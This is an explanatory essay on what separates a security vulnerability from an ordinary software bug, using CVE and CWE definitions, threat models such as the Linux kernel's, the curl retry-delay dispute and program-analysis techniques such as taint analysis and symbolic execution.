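# What distinguishes a security vulnerability from an ordinary software bug

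## Terms, definitions and the question about training data

A security vulnerability is a flaw in a piece of software that someone can use to break the rules on who may read, change or interrupt what. It is one kind of software defect among many. Most defects lose work, give wrong answers or annoy users without handing anybody a power they should not have, and whoever maintains the software has to sort one kind from the other. The code alone often does not settle the matter. Take this function in the programming language C:

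```c
void print_label(const char *label)
{
    char line[32];
    strcpy(line, label);
    puts(line);
}
```

The function sets aside a 32-byte buffer, copies a piece of text into it and prints it. The copying routine, `strcpy`, copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, and the function never checks the text's length. Text of 31 characters fits, along with its zero byte. Longer text runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it.

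If the rest of the program only ever calls this function with the words "start" and "stop", the overflow never happens. If the label comes from a settings file that only the machine's administrator can edit, a long label may crash the program, which is a bug, but an administrator who can already stop the program gains nothing by crashing it. If the label arrives in a message from the internet, a stranger can choose its length and contents, and can crash the program or perhaps do worse. The function is the same in all three cases. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of language models that search for vulnerabilities, makes the same distinction, counting a crash on an attacker's input as a vulnerability and the same crash on a malformed internal configuration file as a bug.

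### Bugs, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A bug, as used here, is a defect that makes a program behave differently from how its authors or users intended. A weakness is a type of flaw, such as a missing length check, that can lead to a vulnerability in some settings. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit.

*Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009), written for the US non-profit MITRE Corporation, explains the difference using `strcpy`, the routine in the function above. A `strcpy` call with no limit on length is a weakness, since it might overflow the buffer if an attacker can supply text that is too long. A vulnerability exists once the weakness is in a specific product and lets somebody reach data or actions outside their allotted area. MITRE maintains the standard list of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which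 gives each type a number. An out-of-bounds write, for instance, is CWE-787. A publicly known vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE identifier instead, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has at least four definitions of *weakness*, one of which amounts to "poor coding practices".

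The "allotted area" depends on security policy, the stated or implied rules on who may read, change or interrupt what. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes such a policy as generally implicit, present only in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Christey and Harris distinguish the policy a developer intends from the one the code implements, and a vulnerability may exist where the two differ. The intended policy for `print_label` is easy to guess. No developer writes down that strangers may not overwrite the program's memory, because no developer would want to allow it. It is harder to guess whether one customer of a web shop may see another customer's name, since some products show names on purpose.

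An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability to violate the security policy. Exploitability is whether anyone can build an exploit, and how easily.

### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program authorises software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and others to assign CVE numbers under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability in four parts, which require different kinds of knowledge.

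| Wording of the definition | What someone needs to know to apply it |
|---|---|
| "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" | The code |
| "that can be exploited" | The code, and what an attacker can send to it or do to it |
| "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability" | What the code does, and whose secrets, data or service it touches |
| "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy" | Rules that people have set or take for granted |

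Some of the detailed guidance concerns how code behaves. Behaviour should not count as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making the target less available. If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow happens first, the two count as one vulnerability.

Much of the rest of the CVE Program's guidance depends on what people decide, document and accept. When a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, the numbering authorities should agree. An insecure default setting should count if it is surprising or poorly documented, but an authority may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented, so documentation can change whether the same code counts as a vulnerability. Physical attacks should count only where the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy against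 them. A change in attitudes can also create a vulnerability, and the program gives the example of protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted. For hard cases, the program relies on the authorities' judgment and expects disputes.

The catalogue is therefore an imperfect standard for testing people or models. An authority that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning a number, so some entries describe doubtful cases. The catalogue also omits some vulnerabilities. Those in products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a directive that the catalogue is not comprehensive.

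### From bug to failure

NIST's Bugs Framework is a formal vocabulary for how a coding mistake turns into harm. Bojanova (2024), in *Bugs Framework (BF)*, starts from the operation, the smallest piece of code that takes something in, processes it and gives something out. A bug is a defect in the operation itself. A fault is a defect in what the operation works on, such as a wrong size or a pointer (a stored memory address) that has strayed outside its object. Either one leads to an error, a bad result, which then becomes the fault of the next operation. In the framework's notation each weakness is one link of the form

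⟨bug or fault, operation⟩ → error,

and a vulnerability is a chain of such links. The chain ends in a final error, meaning undefined or exploitable behaviour, which an attacker can turn into a failure: the violation of a security requirement.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, shows the links. The library accepted a message along with the sender's statement of how long it was, and sent the message back. Bojanova (2023), in *The Bugs Framework (BF)*, gives the chain:

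1. The code does not check the stated length against an upper limit. This is the bug.
2. The program goes on to use a size that does not match the object in memory.
3. A pointer moves past the end of that object.
4. The copying routine reads what lies there, a buffer over-read. This is the final error.
5. An attacker who exploits the over-read obtains sensitive information. This is the failure.

Only a repair at the first step resolves the vulnerability; later repairs mitigate it. Bojanova complains that the CVE entry for Heartbleed lists the over-read as the root cause.

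The bug can be even further from the damage it causes. In the BadAlloc pattern, which covers more than 25 CVE entries, a memory allocator fails to check a requested size before doing arithmetic on it. On a 32-bit system, the largest value a size can take is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295. A request for 1,073,741,825 items of 4 bytes each comes to 4,294,967,300, which wraps round to 4. The allocator returns 4 bytes, but the program behaves as if it had four billion, and a later write lands outside the buffer.

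The steps up to the final error describe what the program does when it runs. The step from that error to a failure also needs an attacker and a requirement to violate. Bojanova's method for finding the root cause works backwards from the failure, which suits an investigation after an attack. Someone with a new bug report has to work forwards from the bug, without knowing whether it leads to a failure.

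### Four questions

Going forwards, the task comes down to four questions, in this order:

1. Whom must the program withstand?
2. Does their input reach the defect, and how far does it control the defect's effect?
3. What does the defect then do?
4. Can someone exploit that effect?

The *CVE criteria* of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of the bodies that assign CVE numbers, set four requirements. The issue must be in released software, an outside party must realistically be able to trigger it, it must have a security impact, and it must violate a property the system is designed to enforce.

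A threat model states which attackers matter, what they can do and what the program protects. A central part of it is the trust boundary, the point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Few projects write down their threat model. *Antiproof* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding vulnerabilities, had language models infer the trust boundaries from official documentation because the programs under test had no precise threat model. The choice of attacker alone can decide whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. *Chai* (2026), which describes a similar system for software that checks digital signatures and login tokens, reserves "vulnerability" for cases where its assumed attacker can subvert a security decision. If a library breaks its specification but exploiting the flaw would require a partially trusted party or an unusual configuration,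 *Chai* calls the finding a "security bug".

The next consideration is whether an attacker can reach the defect. If an earlier part of the program cuts every label down to 20 characters, no message from the internet can overflow the buffer in `print_label`. An attacker who can reach a defect may still have little control over it. One who can choose both the length of the overflow and the bytes in it is in a stronger position than one who can only trigger it. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) uses the range of values an attacker can control to separate more security-critical bugs from less critical ones.

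The effect of a defect may be hard to determine. An overflow in C is undefined behaviour, so the language standard places no requirement on what happens afterwards. Other flaws produce no error. MITRE's glossary describes a class of problems, often called "business logic" flaws, that look like legitimate behaviour to anyone who does not know the rules of the business.

For exploitation, *Antiproof* requires that the attacker gain a new capability, such as running code, reading or writing files, bypassing a login or denying service to others. A crash in a test setup may not meet this requirement. *CyberDualEval* (2026) separates an explanation of a flaw, a proof of concept that triggers it, and an exploit that gains the attacker something. Its example is CVE-2016-5399, a flaw in the web language PHP where poor error handling could lead to a write outside a buffer. A proof of concept demonstrates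 the bug by crashing PHP under a memory sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory accesses, but gives an attacker nothing further.

All four questions assume that somebody has already noticed the missing check. Finding a defect and classifying it are different tasks, and a person or a model may be good at one and poor at the other. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* a model searches code for every kind of defect in a single pass and labels each finding as a bug or a vulnerability. A review then tests whether an attacker can reach each defect. The study reports false alarms separately for bugs and vulnerabilities because a model that is precise about one may not be precise about the other.

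### Pretraining, filters and two hypotheses

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous corpus of text and code. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more likely. Repeating this over the whole corpus teaches the model grammar, facts and how to program. A corpus filter removes chosen material before pretraining. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes the usual methods, which are keyword lists, blocks on whole websites, and classifiers (smaller models trained to recognise a kind of content). A filter may remove whole documents or single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did in their experiments on medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*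 (2026). The idea is that a model cannot learn something if the corpus contains no material that teaches it. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), some developers of leading models have publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content.

Could a filter take away the ability to tell a vulnerability from a bug? That depends on where the ability comes from.

One hypothesis is that a model's judgment about which bugs are dangerous rests on knowing which flaws attackers have used before and which harmless-looking crashes turned out to matter. This knowledge is found mainly in writing about attacks and defences, so a model trained without that writing might still program well but lack the judgment. Christey and Harris lend this some support by referring to a "researcher's instinct" that is hard to describe or teach to outsiders. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*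 (2026) argues that models cannot separate signal from noise because they have never seen records of failed attacks. But it explains that such records are mostly unpublished, and filtering cannot remove records that are not in the training data.

Training experiments also provide evidence. *CyberForge* (2026) planted weaknesses in real C and C++ projects and trained models on recorded attempts at the resulting tasks. Scores on SEC-bench, a test of security work, rose by 3.3 to 14.7 points for all six pairings of student and teacher models. The models also improved on a test in three other programming languages. So they learned skills that apply beyond C and C++, but the scores do not show whether these were security skills or only practice at navigating large programs.

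The rival hypothesis is that the distinction follows from program semantics (what a program does on every possible input) plus a short statement of the rules. The verdicts on `print_label` required the behaviour of `strcpy`, the size of an array, the origin of the label and a sentence about who is trusted, but no history of past attacks. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 tools that inspect code for security flaws, notes that many vulnerabilities originate in general programming defects. If this hypothesis is right, a filter could damage a model's judgment only by damaging its understanding of programs. Security and general programming also share vocabulary. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks hazardous text instead of deleting it, the keywords for cybersecurity include `mov`, `push` and `call`, which are processor instructions common in ordinary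 compiled programs.

The word "short" is doubtful here because security policies are mostly implicit. If there are hundreds of unwritten assumptions about a product, knowing which ones to make may itself be security knowledge.

Published accounts of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in 2026 to a limited group because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, do not settle the question about the corpus. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that the gains came from reinforcement learning aimed at security, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model that never practised security tasks may still have read thousands of vulnerability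 reports during pretraining, and one that did practise them may have learned the skill that way, after any filtering of the corpus. A cleaner test would be to take a model that codes well but has seen no security writing, give it the rules for a product, and have it sort that product's bugs. It should do badly if the ability rests on security-specific knowledge, and about as well as a model trained on an unfiltered corpus if semantics and the stated rules are enough.

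## Deciding whom the program must be protected from

To decide whom a program must be protected from, a triager, the person who sorts incoming bug reports, lists the parties that interact with it and notes what each may already do and what it must not gain. A defect is an ordinary bug, however severe the crash, if it gives no party anything it lacked. If it might give a party something that party must not have, later checks decide whether it is a vulnerability.

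Microsoft's *Application crash reported as security vulnerability* (2017) goes through such a list for one report. A Windows application had a use-after-free, meaning that it kept using memory it had already released. To trigger it, a user had to open a menu, set some checkboxes and click OK. The triagers asked who the attacker was, who the victim was and what privileges the attacker gained. They first considered a remote attacker. No file or message could set off the crash, so the attacker would have to talk the victim through every step, and someone with that much influence could tell the victim to download and run a malicious program instead. To give the reporter the benefit of the doubt, they then considered an attacker the report had not mentioned, malware already running on the machine with ordinary rights. It might try to take over a copy of the application running with administrator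 rights, but Windows does not let a program with lower rights operate the menus and buttons of one with higher rights, so the malware could not trigger the crash that way. The triagers concluded that it was a simple bug.

### One defect in four settings

If nothing earlier in the program shortens the label in `print_label`, the function with the 32-byte buffer, then whether the bug is a vulnerability depends on who chooses the label and what that party could already do.

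| Setting | Who chooses the label | What they can already do | What the overflow could add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tool run by its own user | The user | Run any program with their own rights | Nothing | Bug |
| Network server | Any stranger who can connect | Send requests | Stopping the service, perhaps running code on the server | Vulnerability |
| Program running with raised privileges | An ordinary user of the machine | Run programs with their own rights | Perhaps running code with the administrator's rights | Vulnerability |
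| Library whose documentation limits labels to 31 characters | The developer of the calling program | Run any code inside that program | Nothing | No vulnerability in the library; one in any caller that passes on a stranger's label unchecked |

In the command-line tool, a user who overflows the buffer can at most take over a program they already control. The case is less clear if the tool reads its labels from a file, because a stranger may have written the file. The maintainers of GNU Binutils, a set of tools for building and inspecting compiled programs, assume trusted input in their security document and tell anyone with a suspicious file to run the tools in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. Clifton (2026), in *RFC*, proposed that wording because almost all the recent CVEs for the tools came from crashes on fuzzed input (files that a testing program had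 randomly garbled). Another project could reasonably decide that people will open strangers' files and that its tools must handle them safely.

The server is the simplest case, since a stranger has no right to stop the service for everyone else.

In the third setting, the user is at the same keyboard as in the first, but the program can have rights that the user lacks. On Unix-like systems, an administrator can mark a program as SUID, so that it runs with its owner's rights, often the administrator's, no matter who starts it. The user may then gain something by attacking a program they started themselves. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-4911* describes a flaw of this kind, a buffer overflow in the part of the GNU C Library that loads programs into memory. The overflow occurs while the loader processes an environment variable, a setting that users can give to any program they start. Exploiting it in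 an ordinary program would give users no rights they didn't already have, but a local attacker who set the variable and then started a SUID program could run code with elevated privileges.

It is harder to decide whom a library must be protected from, since its developers do not know who will call it. The specification of `strcpy`, a library function, leaves the length to the caller, so the missing check is a flaw in `print_label`, not in `strcpy`. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010) applies the same reasoning to a Windows function that expects a pointer to an object. A reporter had passed it a pointer to arbitrary data and obtained an exploitable crash, but admitted that no known application called the function that way. Anyone who can write such a call is already running code and doesn't need the crash. If an application did pass on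 a stranger's data, the flaw would be in the application, just as it would be if an application used the system's delete function to delete any file a stranger named. *What is a Security Bug?* (2026), an essay by the developer Michael Sweet, likewise attributes an incorrect call to the developer rather than to an attacker, although the application may still be exploitable.

The answer would change if the documentation did not state the 31-character limit. The GNU C Library's *SECURITY.md* treats a buffer overflow as a security bug if the data triggering it could conceivably come from an untrusted source. In a bug report for the same library, one reporter argued for a stricter rule. Nobody can foresee every use of a popular library, the reporter said, so any memory error in it deserves a CVE. A glibc maintainer replied that the input has to be untrusted, and that the reporter was free to apply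 a stricter rule to the libraries they used. The reporter is right that library authors cannot know all their callers, but the word "conceivably" already allows for much of that uncertainty without counting calls that only a careless developer could make.

### The Linux kernel's threat model

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and shares out the hardware among programs and users. In spring 2026 its developers wrote down what it protects and from whom. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, the patch that added the text, explains that people were using automated tools to find bugs all over the kernel and reporting them as security problems, when most were regular bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel developer, wrote that he wanted a written definition partly so that he could stop repeating that the kernel trusts the hardware once a driver is attached to it. Linus Torvalds,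 who created Linux, merged the text on 15 May, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*.

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's current documentation, assumes that the hardware behaves according to its specification. If it does, the kernel guarantees two kinds of protection by default. First, ordinary users can keep their files, memory, running programs and communications private from one another. Second, Linux divides an administrator's power into separate permissions called capabilities, and a user without elevated capabilities cannot change the kernel's configuration or memory, grant anyone capabilities they do not have, or bring the system down. Intercepting other users' network traffic requires one particular capability, and observing their running programs requires another.

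A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a security breach. If an attacker can use the bug only after breaking another guarantee, Tarreau's text classes it as a mere weakness. (MITRE uses "weakness" in a different sense.) For example, many programs place a secret value next to their buffers and check it before a function returns, stopping if an overflow has changed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-1010022* describes a way round this check in the GNU C Library, in which the attacker also overwrites the stored copy used for comparison. The attacker must already have overflowed a buffer to reach that copy, so Red Hat does not consider the bypass a vulnerability. The library's maintainers treat it as a hardening issue, meaning a gap in the extra defences that limit the damage from other bugs. Classing such bugs as weaknesses stops triagers from counting one attack twice. An attacker who has found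 an overflow can still use the bypass, however, and kernel developers still want reports of weaknesses so that they can fix them as regular bugs.

Much of the document lists what does not count as a vulnerability:

- Actions by root, the account with every permission, and more generally by anyone who already holds the permission that the action needs, provided that no further boundary is crossed.
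- Crashes and corruption from a crafted file-system image, that is, a disk's contents with its internal bookkeeping deliberately damaged. Mounting a disk (attaching it so that its files become readable) is a privileged operation, and the administrator answers for what they mount.
- Misbehaviour caused by devices that break the specification their driver follows, including fake USB devices. A driver documented as hardened against hostile input is an exception.
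- Ways round a hardening measure without a demonstrable exploit path. An example is defeating the random placement of code and data in memory, when the attacker has nothing to do with the knowledge gained.

The treatment of devices has changed since May. Tarreau's patch listed fake USB devices among laboratory conditions, along with simulators and machines with tens of thousands of processors, and put file-system images under a separate heading. The current text covers both under one principle: a driver follows a specification, and a bug exposed by a device or disk that violates it is a regular bug. This principle is easier to apply to a device that nobody has listed. Although the document is about whom to trust, it also excludes some bugs because they are impractical to exploit. Building a working keyboard emulator to read seven leftover bytes of memory does not count, because the effort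 exceeds the benefit by orders of magnitude.

Torvalds approved of writing down the scope and wanted to go further. In a message that Tarreau quoted and answered on 6 May, he proposed sending any security bug found with ordinary AI tools to public mailing lists, because others with the same tools will find it too. Tarreau had seen up to three reports of one issue within two days and mostly agreed, but he wanted an exception for the rare case where the finder's own work had been decisive. Under the guidance that Torvalds merged, reporters should treat AI-found bugs as public. When he announced a new test version of the kernel shortly afterwards, he called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* recounts. His rule affects only where a report goes. As Tarreau summarized on 8 May,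 a bug that affects the threat model is a security bug whether or not someone used AI to find it.

Applying a written threat model still takes judgment. According to its opening, local users will get a fair share of the machine's resources. In June Askar Safin (2026), replying to *Documentation*, pointed out that, read literally, this makes it a security bug if the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, is unfair. He also objected to the statement that the kernel's defences against faulty hardware are best-effort, not guaranteed. Someone could conclude from it that the next Meltdown, a processor flaw that exposed protected memory, would be an ordinary bug. Under the model, ordinary users also must not exhaust the system's resources without limit, but Safin says most systems set no default limit on how much memory or how many processes a user may take.

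In *Documentation*, Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) told Safin to use his judgment, since "this isn't a legal document". He wrote that a bug is a security bug if it lets an ordinary user crash the system, but that missing resource limits are a matter for the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. He added that the kernel developers would consider doubtful cases individually. The developers have since corrected a file name that Safin queried, but have left the promise of a fair share in the text.

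This exchange bears on whether a short statement of the rules is enough to sort bugs. Tarreau's file came to 236 lines, which is short for a program as large as the kernel, and developers can use it to classify a great many reports without referring to past attacks. Safin's reading of "fair share" fails because any kernel developer knows that a slow turn on the processor is a performance complaint. The document leaves out that knowledge, which isn't about attacks.

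### A boundary drawn by interface

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's criteria cover software written in the programming languages Erlang, Elixir and Gleam. Like the kernel's developers, the Foundation asks whether the attacker crosses a boundary. In its example, which is similar to `print_label`, a function that crashes on invalid input has a bug, but the bug is a vulnerability only if someone can trigger the crash across a trust boundary.

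The kernel's developers sort bugs mainly by permission, while the Foundation also sorts them by interface. Code that its authors mark as internal lies outside the security boundary. In Elixir, they do this by writing `@moduledoc false` in a module or `@doc false` above a function. A flaw that an attacker could exploit only by calling internal code directly does not count as a vulnerability. This exclusion does not apply if a public function passes the attacker's input to the internal function, because the attacker then doesn't have to call the internal function directly.

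A triager can learn from one line in the source how the developers meant outsiders to use a function, so this part of the boundary is much easier to find than the kernel's trust in its hardware. The rest of the Foundation's checklist takes more thought. The triager has to judge whether the flaw affects people who follow the documented practices, and whether a change to the product itself could fix it. The flaw may not qualify as a vulnerability if exploiting it requires a user to ignore warnings or switch off security features. All of this depends on good documentation. If a project never marks its internal functions, the triager has to guess which functions outsiders were meant to use.

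### The curl retry delay, CVE-2020-19909

Written criteria have not prevented disputes. The best-known recent one concerns curl, a command-line tool for transferring data over the internet. Its `--retry-delay` option sets how many seconds curl waits before it repeats a failed transfer. The program multiplies the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a large enough number overflows. Stenberg (2023), in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, gives an example for a 64-bit machine:

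18,446,744,073,709,552 × 1,000 = 18,446,744,073,709,552,000

A 64-bit number can take 2⁶⁴, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, different values. The result wraps round to 384, so curl waits 384 milliseconds instead of half a billion years. (Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote 384 seconds, and a reader corrected him in the comments.) On Windows, where curl uses 32-bit numbers here, a delay of about 25 days is enough to cause the overflow.

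Jason Lee reported this to the curl project in July 2019. The security team judged it a plain bug and fixed it within two days. Four years later an anonymous person obtained a CVE number for it, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores to CVE entries, gave it 9.8 out of 10. After Stenberg complained, the NVD cut the score to 3.3. Stenberg (2023) prints both assessments in *Bogus CVE follow-ups*. In the first, the NVD assumed an attacker with no account, working over the network, who could severely damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the second, it assumed a user with an account on the machine, whose only possible effect was to slightly reduce availability. The NVD explained that it assumes the worst when information is lacking, so the 9.8 resulted from how little information the entry contained.

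Stenberg rejected even the lower score. He argued that retrying without delay is not a denial of service, since a browser makes many transfers at once when it opens a page, and curl does the same when a user gives it two addresses. Others objected that a signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so anything could happen. He answered that tests on many platforms and compilers show no security problem. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), MITRE kept the entry, citing a valid weakness and a possible denial of service from curl retrying far more often than requested, but marked it as disputed.

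The list of parties gives a more direct argument than the harmlessness of retries. Jacobs (2026), in *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis*, a write-up of a talk he gave with Art Manion, notes that anyone who can set the option can already run commands. They would gain nothing even if the overflow let them execute code of their choice. The same reasoning applies to MITRE's retries, since a person who wants curl to retry often can ask for a short delay. For the bug to matter, a web service would have to let strangers choose the delay, enforce a minimum of, say, a minute, and pass the number to curl. The overflow would then let a stranger get past the minimum. Nobody in the dispute named such a service, and on the evidence offered, Stenberg was right to call the overflow a bug rather than a vulnerability.

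Jacobs and Manion think disputes like this persist because of what a CVE entry contains. They compared 29 published definitions of a vulnerability and found that none handled the disputed cases well. They define a vulnerability as a disposition (a standing tendency, as glass has to shatter) of a system *S*, arising from a fault *f*, that appears as a security failure *F* when conditions *C* hold. The security failure separates a vulnerability from a bug. CVE entries have places for the system and the fault, but they don't require a structured statement of who must do what for the attack to succeed, or which rule it breaks. For curl, the entry contained the product and the words "integer overflow", but the dispute was entirely about the conditions and the security failure.

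### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

Maintainers complain more often about reports that assume an attacker whom the project excludes, and they now see this mistake in AI-written reports too. Raymond Chen (2026), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by changing certain system settings. Only an administrator can change those settings, which exist to set security policy. Chen had published nearly the same story before. Such reports take time to dismiss, even when they look absurd at first, as the 2010 report about the object pointer did. Microsoft's security team took five days to close that one because someone had to check every supported version of Windows for a real flaw.

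The opposite mistake is to miss a boundary that a later use of the code creates. If a developer puts the command-line tool from the table behind a web form, it becomes the network server, even though its code hasn't changed. Similarly, a researcher found that a crafted image of HFS+, an Apple file system that Linux can also read, made the Linux kernel write outside a buffer, and published an exploit that gave an ordinary user of the Linux distribution Ubuntu 22.04 elevated rights. The kernel team otherwise assigns CVE numbers broadly, but it rejected this one. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-0927*, it did so because only an administrator can mount such an image, and it applied the same rule to cases where the administrator has delegated mounting. Solar Designer (2025), in *Linux kernel*, reports that Ubuntu delegates mounting through a default rule, which lets whoever sits at the machine plug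 in removable media and have the system mount them automatically. Ubuntu's developers fixed the bug for that reason.

A vulnerability belongs to a particular product, so both verdicts can be correct. The flaw was a vulnerability in Ubuntu 22.04, because a person with a USB stick and no special rights could gain administrator rights, but it was an ordinary bug in the kernel under the terms its developers set. Solar Designer suggested assigning such CVEs to the distribution instead of the kernel. Vyukov (2025), in *REJECTED*, doubted that "trusted" had a clear meaning for a disk image, since the person who hands it over may be a trusted employee with bad intentions. He proposed excluding only images that a file-system checker flags as corrupt, but the kernel's current threat model excludes crafted images whether or not a checker would catch them.

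USB devices raise the same difficulty. While Tarreau was drafting, Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that Chrome OS must withstand malicious devices, that Qubes OS probably must too, and that Cellebrite's tools already break into machines through the kernel's USB code. Tarreau accepted that people may have good reasons to disagree, but said the document describes what the kernel trusts now. In an exchange that Tarreau answered on 28 April, Kroah-Hartman held that groups with a stricter threat model, such as Android, should send patches to support it. Some parts of the kernel already have a different threat model. Landlock, which lets a program restrict its own access, exists to contain programs that may become malicious. In July, Salaün (2026), in *landlock*, proposed a separate threat model that treats every restricted program as potentially malicious.

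The kernel's document can save a triager from spending days on reports about administrators attacking themselves, but a triager who checks nothing else would close the HFS+ report and leave Ubuntu's users exposed. Under the kernel's guidance, people who are unsure should report privately, because the kernel's security team would rather sort a doubtful report than miss a real vulnerability.

To place the boundary in these cases, a triager had to know who runs the program and with what rights, where its input comes from, and what its maintainers promise. Nearly all of this is in ordinary technical documentation. Only Obenour's argument about USB drew on what attackers do in practice.

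## Checking whether an attacker's input reaches and controls the defect

After deciding whom a program must withstand, a triager follows those parties' input through the code to see whether it reaches the defect and how much it can change there. A person can do this by reading, but there is often too much to read. Syzbot, a service that automatically tests the Linux kernel, listed 1,561 open bugs in December 2024, according to Guilhem Lacombe and Sébastien Bardin's *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*. Researchers have built tools to do this work, which required them to define "reaches" and "controls" exactly.

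### Taint analysis

A source is a place where outside data enters a program, such as a call that reads a message from the network. A sink is a place where that data could do harm, such as the `strcpy` call in `print_label`. Taint analysis puts a tag on data at each source, passes the tag on to everything the program computes from that data, and checks for tags at the sinks. In this fragment, `memcpy` copies `total` bytes into a buffer:

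```c
int n = read_from_network();    /* source: n gets a tag   */
int total = n + 8;              /* tagged, because n is   */
int limit = 64;                 /* no tag                 */
memcpy(buf, msg, total);        /* sink: total has a tag  */
```

If a value has no tag when it arrives at a sink, the attacker cannot change it on the path that the program took. A copy of `limit` bytes would be the same size whatever the message contained. But an attacker may also influence which path the program takes. If the code sets `mode` to 2 when `n` is above 100 and to 1 otherwise, the attacker chooses `mode` by choosing `n`, but `mode` has no tag because the programmer wrote the values 1 and 2. Some tools track this influence by also tagging whatever the program sets after testing a tagged value, which produces many more tags.

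A taint tag alone does not show that an attacker can change a value. Suppose a program reads `x` from the network and continues only if `x` passes two separate tests, `x >= 0` and `x <= 0`. After both tests, `x` can only be 0, but it keeps its tag because taint analysis handles one instruction at a time and never combines the tests. In 24 of the 251 cases that Lacombe and Bardin measured, taint analysis tagged a value that no input could change.

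### Path constraints and symbolic execution

An attacker's input can also reach a defect without triggering it. For example, the label "start" causes the program to call `strcpy` in `print_label` but doesn't overflow the buffer. *The Impact of Magma* (2026), a paper on a test suite for bug-finding tools, counts a bug as reached when execution arrives at it, and as triggered only when the condition for the fault also holds.

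Symbolic execution can check that condition. The tool runs the program with algebraic unknowns in place of the input. At each branch, it records the condition the unknowns must meet for the program to take that branch. All the conditions along one path make up its path constraint. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the constraint, and either finds an input that makes the program follow that path or shows that none exists.

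Let *n* be the length of a label from the internet, and suppose the program rejects labels longer than 20 characters before it calls `print_label`. The path constraint at `strcpy` is *n* ≤ 20, and the overflow requires *n* ≥ 32. No number satisfies both, so the overflow cannot happen on this path, although taint analysis would still flag the label. If the limit were 40, the solver could return *n* = 32, and the triager could test the program with a label of that length.

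A program often has too many paths for a tool to search them all for an input that reaches the defect. Thirty independent two-way branches in a row give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and loops add more. Tools therefore stop at some maximum path length or follow only a few paths, and no tool can determine whether a defect is reachable in every program. The triager can check any input the tool finds by running the program on it, but if the tool reaches its limit without finding one, the defect may still be reachable by a path the tool did not follow.

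### Bugs that need luck

A solver can choose any value in the input, including values the attacker has no say in. Girol, Farinier and Bardin, in *Not All Bugs Are Created Equal*, proposed a stricter property in 2021 and developed it further in *Introducing robust reachability* (2022). They divide the input into *a*, which the attacker chooses, and *x*, which covers everything else, such as random numbers, the time of day and whatever earlier code left in memory. With ∃ for "there is some" and ∀ for "for every", the two properties are:

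- **Reachability:** ∃*a* ∃*x* such that the program triggers the bug on input (*a*, *x*).
- **Robust reachability:** ∃*a* ∀*x* such that the program triggers the bug on input (*a*, *x*).

When a bug lies behind a random secret, an attacker may be able to reach it without controlling whether the attack succeeds. In one example, the attacker supplies a number *n*, and the program writes the letter "a" *n* times into an 8-byte buffer. The attacker wants to overwrite the return address, which is further along in memory and determines where the program continues when the function ends. The compiler has placed a canary between the buffer and the return address, like the one in Red Hat's glibc case. The canary is a random 4-byte value, and the program stops if it has changed. The letter "a" is the byte 0x61, so an overflow that reaches the return address also sets the canary to 0x61616161, and the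 attack works only if the canary already had that value.

The bug is reachable because *n* = 42 reaches it if the canary is already 0x61616161. Two symbolic execution tools, angr and BINSEC, therefore report it. But the canary has that value in only one run out of 2³². The bug is not robustly reachable, since no single *n* reaches it for every canary value. When Girol and colleagues switched the protection off by labelling the canary as attacker-chosen, their modified version of BINSEC reported the bug.

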